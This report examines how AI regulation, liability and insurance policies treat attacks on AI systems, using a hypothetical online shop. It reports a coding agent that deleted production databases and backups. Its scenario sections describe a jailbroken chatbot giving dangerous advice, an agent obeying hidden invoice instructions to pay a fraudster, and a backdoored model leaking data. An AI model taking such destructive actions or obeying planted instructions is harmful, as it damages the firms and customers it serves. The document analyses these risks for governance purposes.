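| AI Act, Article 15 | Poisoning and adversarial inputs in high-risk systems | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Weak information from suppliers | The same | Tied to the high-risk dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Jailbreaks, theft and sabotage of the largest models | The same | Enforceable since August 2026 |
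| AI Act, ban on sexual abuse imagery | Safeguards that users can easily get around | 7% or €35 million | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Injury or damage from defective software | None; the firm pays compensation | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from the largest models | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |

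In Europe, the limit for smaller firms that breach Article 15 is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. If Larkfield turns over €4 million a year, the most it could pay is €120,000. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments extended this treatment to "small mid-caps", firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

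Some American states give a legal defence to firms that follow NIST guidance. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans AI built for certain harmful purposes, such as inciting crime. A firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's Generative AI Profile or a comparable framework. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives firms a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including NIST's. That could help an Ohio shop whose AI agent leaked customers' addresses after reading an email with planted instructions.

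Contracts can make security standards binding without a new statute. Private buyers, like the federal government, can require NIST's security controls as a condition of purchase, and a supplier that ignores them breaches the contract. Small firms often face these requirements from larger customers long before they deal with a regulator.

Published guidance can also influence a court's decision on whether a firm took reasonable care. Following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't settle the matter. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners hadn't installed them either. A retailer that let its AI agent change delivery addresses after reading strangers' reviews might similarly be held liable even if every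 other shop did the same. A claimant can use NIST's taxonomy to show that the danger was well known and a remedy was available, even though NIST disclaims any legal effect.

### What the premium might cost one firm

Take a retail group with a turnover of €2 billion that builds its own recruitment system. Suppose that, once the high-risk rules apply, it has a 0.5% chance each year of incurring the maximum fine. That fine is 3% of €2 billion, or €60 million, and the expected penalty is

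0.005 × €60,000,000 = €300,000 a year.

The 0.5% is an assumption, since the rules don't apply until December 2027 and nobody has yet paid a fine under them. The result depends heavily on that figure, and also on how close the fine comes to the maximum.

| Yearly chance of a fine | Expected cost if the fine is €60 million | Expected cost if the fine is €6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €60,000 | €6,000 |
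| 0.5% | €300,000 | €30,000 |
| 2% | €1,200,000 | €120,000 |

Freshfields expects regulators to have considerable discretion over individual fines, so the amounts will be hard to predict. The chance of any fine depends partly on how well regulators are staffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned budget and staff inadequate, but national authorities, not the AI Office, would supervise this retailer's system.

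An expected cost also doesn't show how bad the worst year would be. If the group's profit is 3% of its sales, a €60 million fine would equal a full year's profit. Its directors may reasonably pay more than €300,000 a year to avoid that.

The published estimates of compliance costs are old. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues, also from 2021, estimated that a firm without a quality management system (documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

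If the retail group spreads the one-off costs over five years, compliance costs it roughly €110,000 to €140,000 a year for one system. This estimate is probably too low. Legislators wrote in the 2026 amendments that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected", but they gave no new figure there.

Delay could easily cost more than either. If the recruitment system would save the group €250,000 a month, waiting three months for an assessment costs €750,000, equal to two and a half years of expected fines. Liability is the hardest part to estimate. A recruitment tool is unlikely to cause physical damage, so claims would come mainly from rejected applicants under discrimination and data protection law.

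### Whether the rules reward security or paperwork

The case for such rules is that a firm that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security. Fines and compensation make it bear some of the cost to others. In the worked case, a measure that halved the chance of a fine would save the group €150,000 a year in expected penalties, so it could justify spending that much on the measure. Reporting duties also make companies disclose information they would rather keep private.

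Critics reply that regulators can read documents much more easily than they can measure security. Two recruitment systems might have equally complete files, yet one might contain a backdoor that no affordable test would find. If improving its files is a cheaper way for a firm to reduce the chance of a fine than improving its security, it will improve the files. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking them. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to be required to publish a framework.

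Fixed costs make this worse for small firms. If Larkfield had to set up the same quality management system for its recruitment tool, it would pay roughly €120,000 a year, which is also its maximum possible fine. The Act lets small firms use simplified procedures and documents, which should lower the cost. Without them, a firm like Larkfield might save money by ignoring the rules and risking the fine.

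Paperwork and security overlap more than the critics suggest. After an attack, investigators need inventories of components and logs of what an agent read, although both look like bureaucracy beforehand. Such records help if somebody uses them to find or repair faults, and much less if only inspectors read them.

Rules also differ in how much compliance depends on results. Under the ban on sexual abuse imagery, safeguards must demonstrably work against foreseeable attempts to bypass them, so documents alone aren't enough to comply. Regulators can check this fairly easily by testing whether an image tool produces forbidden pictures. They have no comparable test for a poisoned model, so the provider's records may be the best evidence they can get.

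## What insurance policies cover and exclude

Larkfield can insure against some of its liability for these attacks and some of its own losses. Whether its insurers pay after an attack depends largely on the exact wording of its policies, and American insurers have been changing their wording since 2025. Suppose that Larkfield also trades in the United States and has American policies, since the new standard exclusions (policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover) apply there.

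### Policies that don't mention AI

Four kinds of business insurance policy might cover losses from an attack on an AI system. The table gives the usual purpose of each and an objection its insurer might raise. It draws mainly on two National Law Review articles, one about shrinking cover and one that discusses each type of policy.

| Policy | What it normally pays for | Possible objection to an AI claim |
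|---|---|---|
| General liability | Accidental injury to other people or damage to their property; defamation and similar harms | The firm deployed the AI deliberately, so the harm wasn't an accident |
| Cyber | Break-ins, data leaks and some online fraud | The AI gave a bad answer, but nobody broke in |
| Professional or technology errors (E&O) | Clients' losses from mistakes in the firm's services | Relying on AI output isn't a professional service |
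| Directors' and officers' liability (D&O) | Claims against managers over how they ran the firm | The claim is about the firm's services, not its management |

Most of these policies don't mention AI. Any cover they give for AI losses is called silent cover, and the broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A broad policy with no AI exclusion may pay for a fire or a data leak whatever caused it, but the insurer never priced the AI risk and may dispute the claim.

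Insurers don't always say which policy would pay for an AI loss. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL published four AI loss scenarios: a payment fraud using deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio), a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at an important AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that the report doesn't specify which policy would cover each one.

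### The standard exclusions of January 2026

Most American insurers base their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, with an edition date of January 2026. An insurer adds one to a policy as an endorsement, an amendment to the main text.

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise from generative AI |
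|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms are very short. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. Larkfield's agent clearly fits this definition. The definition doesn't distinguish a firm's own AI from a service it rents. Speakers cited in Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* expect this to give the exclusions a "broad sweep" when claims arrive. Verisk is also considering more optional exclusions, including one for AI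 agents.

The most important words in the forms are "arising out of", which generally require only some connection between the AI and the loss. The AI needn't be the sole or main cause. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts this wording with narrower exclusions for claims "for" a particular loss.

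Courts traditionally expect exclusions to be clear and interpret them narrowly, as the law firm Jones Day notes in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). This gives policyholders some protection, but the new forms are less than a year old, and nobody yet knows how courts will apply these rules to them.

### Exclusions that go further

Some insurers have written broader exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for D&O and E&O policies, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Like ISO's definition, Berkley's fits a chatbot, but it also fits the program that scores Larkfield's orders for fraud, and probably its spam filter. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Berkley's proposed wording reached "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under such wording, an insurer might be able to refuse to defend a lawsuit because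 of an unproven allegation that AI was used.

Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton, another insurer, has used the phrase "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" generative AI in an exclusion. "In any way involving" requires very little causal connection. If a manager at Larkfield used a chatbot to tidy up a contract and the client later sued over the contract's terms, the insurer could at least argue that the exclusion applied.

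Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions. Its head of insurance broking wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. Marsh will recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion. Marsh benefits when its clients can buy cover, but its warning about disputes is reasonable given how broad the definitions are.

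### What the count of 2,369 means

The best-known figure on these exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to building contractors. Bloomberg Law describes it as 2,369 exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. According to Rosanes's fuller account of the same review, Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were already in force. The records covered every state except Minnesota, plus the District of Columbia, and included other lines such as umbrella and E&O policies.

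Insurers in the regulated "admitted" market file their policy wording with state regulators, and may use an exclusion once its filing is in force. The exclusion affects a customer only when the insurer attaches it to that customer's policy, usually at renewal. Larkfield could therefore have a policy without the exclusion even if its insurer has one in force in its state.

Some insurers file wording they don't expect to use soon. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and a spokesman said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. The count also includes each state's filings separately, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably adds at least 40 records. But it misses exclusions in the non-admitted market, where insurers can use wording without these filings.

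There is much less evidence on how many policies contain the exclusions. The broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, reports that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on general liability policies. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far and thinks policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or data, which insurers can also use against AI claims. The law firm Fenwick warns that an insurer can also narrow cover by changing a definition or an application question, so Larkfield would have to compare its renewal documents with last year's line by line.

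### Why cyber insurers went the other way

While general liability insurers were writing exclusions, leading cyber insurers were adding affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes endorsements under which a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, and fraudulent transfers made on deepfake instructions can be covered. Cyber insurers already cover hacking, so attacks that use AI fit their business fairly well.

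A cyber policy may limit what it pays on AI claims through a sublimit, a lower cap for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a policy with $5 million of cover that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some cyber policies also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once. The National Law Review reports that insurers are adding exclusions for "model manipulation" to many cyber policies, which could remove much of the cover for losses from a poisoned model.

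Separate AI policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems, which the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model produced a particular answer, so a strict reading of that exclusion would leave little covered. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no separate policy in the admitted market that replaces the coverage contractors lose to the new exclusions. By contrast, firms could already buy cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies years ago.

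### A jailbroken chatbot gives dangerous advice

A prankster persuades Larkfield's chatbot to play a reckless cleaning expert, asks it how to descale a kettle, and posts its advice online under the shop's name. Another customer follows the advice, injures her lungs and sues.

General liability is the natural policy to claim under, because she suffered a bodily injury. If the policy doesn't mention AI, Larkfield has a good case for coverage. The insurer might argue that Larkfield deployed the chatbot on purpose, but Larkfield didn't intend it to give that advice.

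If the policy included CG 40 47, the insurer would probably refuse Larkfield's claim because the injury arose from text that generative AI wrote. The exclusion has no exception for answers obtained by a jailbreak. CG 40 48 would not exclude the injury claim, but both forms would exclude a claim that the chatbot had defamed a rival kettle maker. In one defamation case, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over a false AI-generated statement that the state's attorney general had sued it.

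If the customer's lawyer also claims that the kettle came without a proper safety label, part of the lawsuit has nothing to do with AI, and Larkfield's insurer may have to pay for the defence of the whole case. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* describes this duty in mixed cases. The duty covers legal costs, but the insurer could still refuse to pay any damages that result from the chatbot's advice.

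Larkfield's other policies probably wouldn't fill the gap. The cyber policy may not pay because nobody broke into Larkfield's systems, and errors and omissions (E&O) policies can exclude bodily injury. Jones Day suggests negotiating exceptions to AI exclusions so that ordinary risks, including bodily injury, stay covered. For a shop that sells household goods, the bodily injury exception is worth more than most of the others.

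### An agent pays a fraudster

A company called Larkfield lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A thief emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use a new bank account, and the agent sends $40,000 to that account.

General liability covers harm to other people, and Larkfield lost its own money, so the ISO exclusions don't matter here. The claim would go to the cyber policy, or to a crime policy if the shop has one. Infosecurity Magazine notes that insurers usually write cyber policies with an intruder in mind. Here the thief never logged in, and the agent made the payment with its own valid access, so a policy that requires unauthorised access to Larkfield's systems might not pay.

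An endorsement that covers security failures caused by AI gives Larkfield a much better case. The fraud wording also needs checking, because deepfake cover concerns people who believe a fake voice or face. The engineering firm Arup, for example, lost $25.6 million when staff approved transfers on a video call with imitations of their colleagues. If Larkfield's policy requires the fraudster to have deceived an employee, the insurer could argue that this fraudster deceived a program. Larkfield should ask for wording that names its AI agents.

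Larkfield also has to prove that there was a thief. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted its production databases and their backups in nine seconds, using an access token with too many permissions. No attacker was involved, and the incident might not trigger a cyber policy. If Larkfield hasn't kept the text of the invoice, its payment could look like the same kind of mistake. Its insurance claim may therefore depend on the same logs that investigators want after an incident.

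Suppose that the insurer accepts the claim and that Larkfield has $250,000 of cyber cover, with an AI sublimit in the same proportion as Infosecurity Magazine's example. The most it can recover is

10% × $250,000 = $25,000,

which leaves the shop to bear $15,000 and any deductible (the first part of a loss, which the customer always pays).

### A supplier's model turns out to be poisoned

Larkfield downloads a customer-service model with a backdoor. Months later an attacker sends the trigger in a chat message, and the agent hands over customers' order histories. Larkfield has to investigate, notify its customers and answer their claims.

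The cyber policy is again the most likely to pay, because personal data has leaked. The National Law Review's article on shrinking cover suggests that cyber insurance may clearly cover data poisoning attacks, but that policies vary widely. An exclusion for model manipulation would describe this attack almost exactly. A strict intrusion requirement could also defeat the claim, because the attacker altered the model before Larkfield had it and afterwards only sent a chat message, as any customer may.

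The law firm Lathrop GPM says in *The AI Coverage Gap* that the new AI exclusions may apply whether a firm developed the AI itself or obtained it from someone else, so Larkfield may not be able to avoid one by blaming its supplier. A separate AI policy might help, but if it covers only models listed in its schedule, Larkfield may have to show that the compressed copy it runs is the model it declared, and show this again after any update.

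The clause on events that hit many customers may matter most. If 2,000 other shops had downloaded the same model, the insurer could treat the attack as one excluded event, even though Larkfield's loss would be the same. Insurers fear such correlated losses, in which one cause hits many policyholders at once. An Aon executive has said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. At $100,000 each, those claims would total $1 billion.

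This clause complicates Larkfield's choice of model. More people have looked for faults in a widely used model, which is a good reason to prefer it to an obscure one. But a fault they all missed would affect many firms, and Larkfield would be less likely to be covered for it.

### Limits, and what Anthropic told investors

For a small shop, the wording of a policy is usually a bigger problem than its maximum payout. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, far more than Larkfield would need.

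The coverage limits themselves are too small for AI developers. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though the reported figures conflicted. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, 30 times Munich Re's limit, to settle a copyright case brought by authors. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't pay all of that. The case did not involve an attack, but it shows how large a bill a developer can face.

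Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. In passages reproduced in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". It also calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

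Companies have good reason to list every danger in a prospectus, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that long lists are common. The statement is therefore weak evidence of how much cover insurers would sell. People in the market say much the same, though. The head of Marsh's insurance broking business says there is too little capacity throughout AI, but that this is changing. The head of the AI insurer Testudo, which benefits if buyers worry about a shortage, says that cover in the billions doesn't exist.

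The shortage also affects firms that rely on a supplier's promise to cover their losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises of this kind with no maximum payout. A customer with such a promise may not need to claim on its own insurance. But if one fault led thousands of customers to claim at once, the supplier's insurance could run out, and the supplier would have to pay the rest itself.

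## How insurers estimate the risk and set a premium

An insurer has to price Larkfield's policy before it knows what the year's claims will be. The premium covers three things:

*P* = *E* + *X* + *k* × (*W* − *E*)

*E* is the expected loss, the claims the insurer would pay on the policy in an average year. *X* is expenses, such as commissions, claims handling and the cost of checking the customer. *W* is the policy's share of all claims in a very bad year, which regulators typically define as one that comes about once in 200 years. The insurer holds capital to pay the part of *W* that exceeds *E*, and *k* is the yearly return that investors want on that capital.

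### A thousand firms and one shared model

Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms, and each has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million to an attack on its AI system. On average, ten firms have this loss each year, for a total of $10 million, so the expected annual loss is $10,000 per policy.

If the losses are independent, bad years are not much worse than average ones. By the binomial formula, 19 or fewer firms suffer a loss in about 199 years out of 200. To cover losses in those years, the insurer needs $9 million of capital on top of the expected $10 million.

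Now suppose that all thousand firms use the same model, and that the only danger is a fault that affects them all at once. Each firm's chance of a loss is still 1%, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

| | Independent losses | One shared model causes every loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | About $19 million | $1 billion |
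| Capital needed beyond average claims | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 10% | $900,000 | $99 million |
| Cost of capital per policy | $900 | $99,000 |
| Premium per policy before expenses | $10,900 | $109,000 |

Few firms would pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

Selling more policies lowers the cost of capital per policy only if the losses are independent. With 10,000 independent firms, that cost falls below $300, but it stays at $99,000 if the firms all share one model. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) derive the general result that the part of the risk that comes from a shared failure doesn't shrink as an insurer adds customers.

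Real portfolios lie between the two cases, and the 1-in-200 rule works poorly for them. If the shared model fails once in 1,000 years and the other losses are independent, the rule requires capital for about $18 million of claims, and the insurer is ruined when the model fails. If it fails six times in 1,000 years, the rule requires capital for $1 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of a widespread model failure precisely enough to tell these two rates apart.

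Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that the conditions for widespread AI losses already exist. Three model suppliers account for more than 80% of business use, and data poisoning, universal jailbreaks or self-spreading prompt injections could affect many systems at once. They still consider the present risk low or manageable, because researchers have only demonstrated such attacks and none has caused a major loss. Many developers also keep a second supplier's model ready as a backup, which helps in an outage but is less effective against planted text that works on both models.

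Cristian Trout, that report's lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells certification and insurance for AI agents. The report's co-authors include insurers, academics and staff of AI companies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites some industry figures who think the report's warnings are overblown and help to sell new products.

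### Little history, and attackers who adapt

Insurers can estimate losses from house fires using decades of claims, but Xu and colleagues note that no comparable record of settled claims exists for AI agents. Even lawsuits are few. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports a little over 700 generative AI suits in the United States between 2020 and 2025. A count of lawsuits also doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Many cases end in private settlements, and public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost.

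AIUC has tried to measure the trend in AI incidents from public data. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of use grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. AIUC warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. It also finds signs that the worst single losses are growing. If both trends are real, premiums could rise even as AI systems become more reliable, because the cost of capital depends on the years with heavy losses.

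Past claims are a poor guide when criminals change their methods. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point to 2019 and 2020, when a surge in ransomware claims surprised cyber insurers and led to large premium increases. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that attackers will play a smaller part in AI risk, which may be true of AI as a whole, since chatbots also make expensive mistakes without an attacker. But jailbreaks, poisoning and planted instructions all involve an attacker, so the comparison with cyber insurance holds for these risks.

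AI systems can also change substantially before a one-year policy expires. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. Larkfield could raise its risk in an afternoon by switching to a model that follows planted instructions far more often, and its premium would stay the same until renewal.

How much a firm uses AI can change just as quickly, particularly when it moves from a trial to full operation. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to base premiums on measured use, as some motor insurers do with recorded driving.

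### Questionnaires and simulated attacks

Most insurers begin by asking customers about their AI systems. ITPro's *What is AI insurance?* lists what underwriters (the people who decide whether to insure a customer and on what terms) want to see: an inventory of models, human checks on high-stakes decisions, monitoring after launch and a plan for AI incidents.

A truthful answer to an insurer can still mislead. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but forgets to switch it on for some old accounts. Human checks can also exist without working well. The broker Lockton warns that autonomous transactions could make human safeguards less effective and lead insurers to change their underwriting and pricing (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

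Underwriters may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market thought their customers managed it adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap between their results is still wide.

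Insurers can learn more about an AI system's risks by attacking it. Hindustan Times reports that they often underwrite AI policies using simulations of how likely errors are. Trout and colleagues propose using ordinary performance tests to estimate how often a system fails, and simulated attacks to show how bad a failure could be. Trout argues that such testing gives AI an advantage over early nuclear power, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which they couldn't do with a reactor.

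For losses caused by attackers, the expected yearly loss is

attacks per year × share that succeed × average cost of a success.

Simulations can estimate the chance that an attack succeeds within a stated number of tries, and can help estimate the loss if it does. They can't estimate how often attacks will be attempted, which depends on how many criminals take an interest in the customer. Two shops with identical agents and test results could have very different losses if one sells kettles and the other sells gold coins.

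Simulated attacks reveal little about poisoning, so insurers, like regulators, have to rely mainly on records of where the model and its training data came from.

Testing costs money too, and small customers' premiums don't cover much of it. Larkfield's expected loss from planted instructions, $12 a month in the earlier example, is only $144 a year. A premium based on that amount couldn't cover a specialist's time. Cyber insurers had the same problem and now scan many customers' systems automatically, which has let them sell more small policies. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to do the same.

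### Certificates and guarantees

A certificate spreads the cost of testing over everyone who relies on it. AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that its security requirements include safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks. According to the audit firm Schellman (2026), AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks, repeats the tests every quarter and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and writes the audit report. The quarterly tests partly address the problem of models changing during the policy year.

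Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives. Three of them work for AIUC, which they disclose. ISO 42001 certifies how a firm manages AI, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework offers no certificate, and STAR for AI focuses on cloud security. Only AIUC-1 requires a system to reach set scores in tests. However, it has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model or cloud service, so an insurer couldn't tell from a certificate whether Larkfield's base model had a backdoor.

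In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company with a policy tied to this certificate. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, including prompt injection, but omits the success rates and the premium.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* identifies a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, tests the product, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The customer chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies similarly paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings were too high. AIUC's founders reply that claims from badly certified agents would cost AIUC money. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, and its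 own announcement says "leading insurers" offer the cover.

Performance guarantees avoid some of these difficulties by covering less. Like a warranty, they refund licence fees or pay related costs if a model misses a stated target, such as 95% accuracy. A few insurers have sold them for years, and they are easier to price because the insurer can measure accuracy on ordinary inputs. That measurement gives little information about attacks or backdoors.

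### Where test results have affected cover or price

No insurer appears to have published a premium that changes by a stated amount with the result of a jailbreak, poisoning or supplier test.

| Possible link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Passing simulated attacks helps a firm get AI cover | The ElevenLabs policy | Documented by the company that certified it |
| Complying with the EU's AI Act is a condition of cover for fines under it | A policy amendment from the insurer QBE, described by AI Central | Documented second-hand |
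| A better test result lowers the premium | Discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance and about 40% in nuclear insurance | Inferred from other kinds of insurance |
| Firms with better test results make fewer claims | No claims record yet | Untested |
| Vetted suppliers or clean training data lower the premium | Advice to underwriters to ask about them | Not documented |

Trout and colleagues propose that AI insurers charge less for systems designed to keep outside text from controlling an agent's actions than for systems that use filters to try to recognise malicious text. The proposal doesn't include a size for the discount. It matches the advice of Britain's NCSC to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

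Xu and colleagues use a loss model to set the premium, which is the expected loss plus a margin and a charge proportional to the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. They price each task separately, using the customer's assets and a log of the agent's actions, so deleting a test file adds much less to the premium than deleting a bank's records. In a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error to $569, from about $17,700 under a flat price for everyone using the same product. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000.

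Much of that improvement is built in, because Xu and colleagues simulated the losses with their own rules, which use the same logs. On 5,000 real coding runs, their risk score had an AUROC of only 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model covers costly actions by agents in general and doesn't estimate how often attacks will happen.

Xu and colleagues separate pricing from prevention, which is their most useful idea for a firm like Larkfield. A premium only moves a loss from the customer to the insurer, but pausing an agent for human review before an irreversible action can prevent the loss. They recommend a pause whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. They also argue that an insurer can price cover for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, but not for an unrestricted general-purpose agent.

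### Whether insurers will enforce good security

Insurers have made new technologies safer before. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and many shops later required its mark on the goods they sold. Insurers of anaesthetists pooled their claims, worked out safer procedures and cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though insurers were only one cause. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* expresses hope for a similar cycle in AI, in which lower premiums reward good practice, which then becomes standard.

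Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to promote it, expecting insurers to find out which protections worked and reward firms for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers instead based premiums on a customer's revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security paid no less. The two expect the same pattern in AI insurance, where a customer's security is even harder to judge, and conclude that only direct regulation will change how companies protect their models.

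Trout accepts much of this history but thinks the market has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and many require multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. The comparison doesn't show that insurance caused the difference, because careful firms may be more likely to buy cover and insurers may turn careless ones away.

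Trout also argues that even crude premiums do some good. If they rise with a company's size and use of AI, they make rapid expansion more expensive. This encourages a firm to deploy fewer agents, but not to choose a safer model.

The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers can get customers to adopt a few easily checked protections, but not that they can measure security precisely. Several of the best defences for agents are easy to check. An insurer could ask Larkfield to prove that code caps refunds, that the agent can't change an address after reading a stranger's review, and that the logs keep the text the agent read. Requiring these protections would improve the shop's security more than offering a discount for cutting its attack success rate from 3% to 2%. Competition discourages such requirements, however, because a strict insurer can lose customers to one that asks fewer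 questions.

Insurers' incentives can also work against safety. Insurers pay for legal claims rather than harm itself, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the reach of their influence therefore depends on how far the law holds firms liable. After some cyber incidents, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the legal risk but made it harder to learn from the attack.

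David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that if an AI company reported a safety issue internally under a voluntary industry agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors. This might make directors act on warnings, but it might also discourage staff from writing them down.

### Who pays for the worst year

No private insurer can pay for losses beyond some size. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI disasters costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves, according to EconoFact. Self-insurance doesn't bring in an independent party with a reason to inspect them, which is most of what supporters want from AI insurance.

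Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. AI developers would insure one another, so each would have a financial reason to object to another's carelessness. American nuclear operators have such a mutual, which inspects plants and gives discounts for good safety. If developers refused, the government could require them to buy insurance and require insurers to provide it through a shared pool.

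Some industry officials want the government to go further and pay the largest losses. The usual model for this is the American nuclear scheme, in which private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Supporters argue that governments would rescue victims and vital industries anyway, so they may as well agree terms beforehand and demand better security in return. They also fear a repeat of 2001, when insurers lost $32.5 billion in the September 11 attacks and withdrew terrorism cover. Lenders required that cover, so building projects stopped until the government stepped in.

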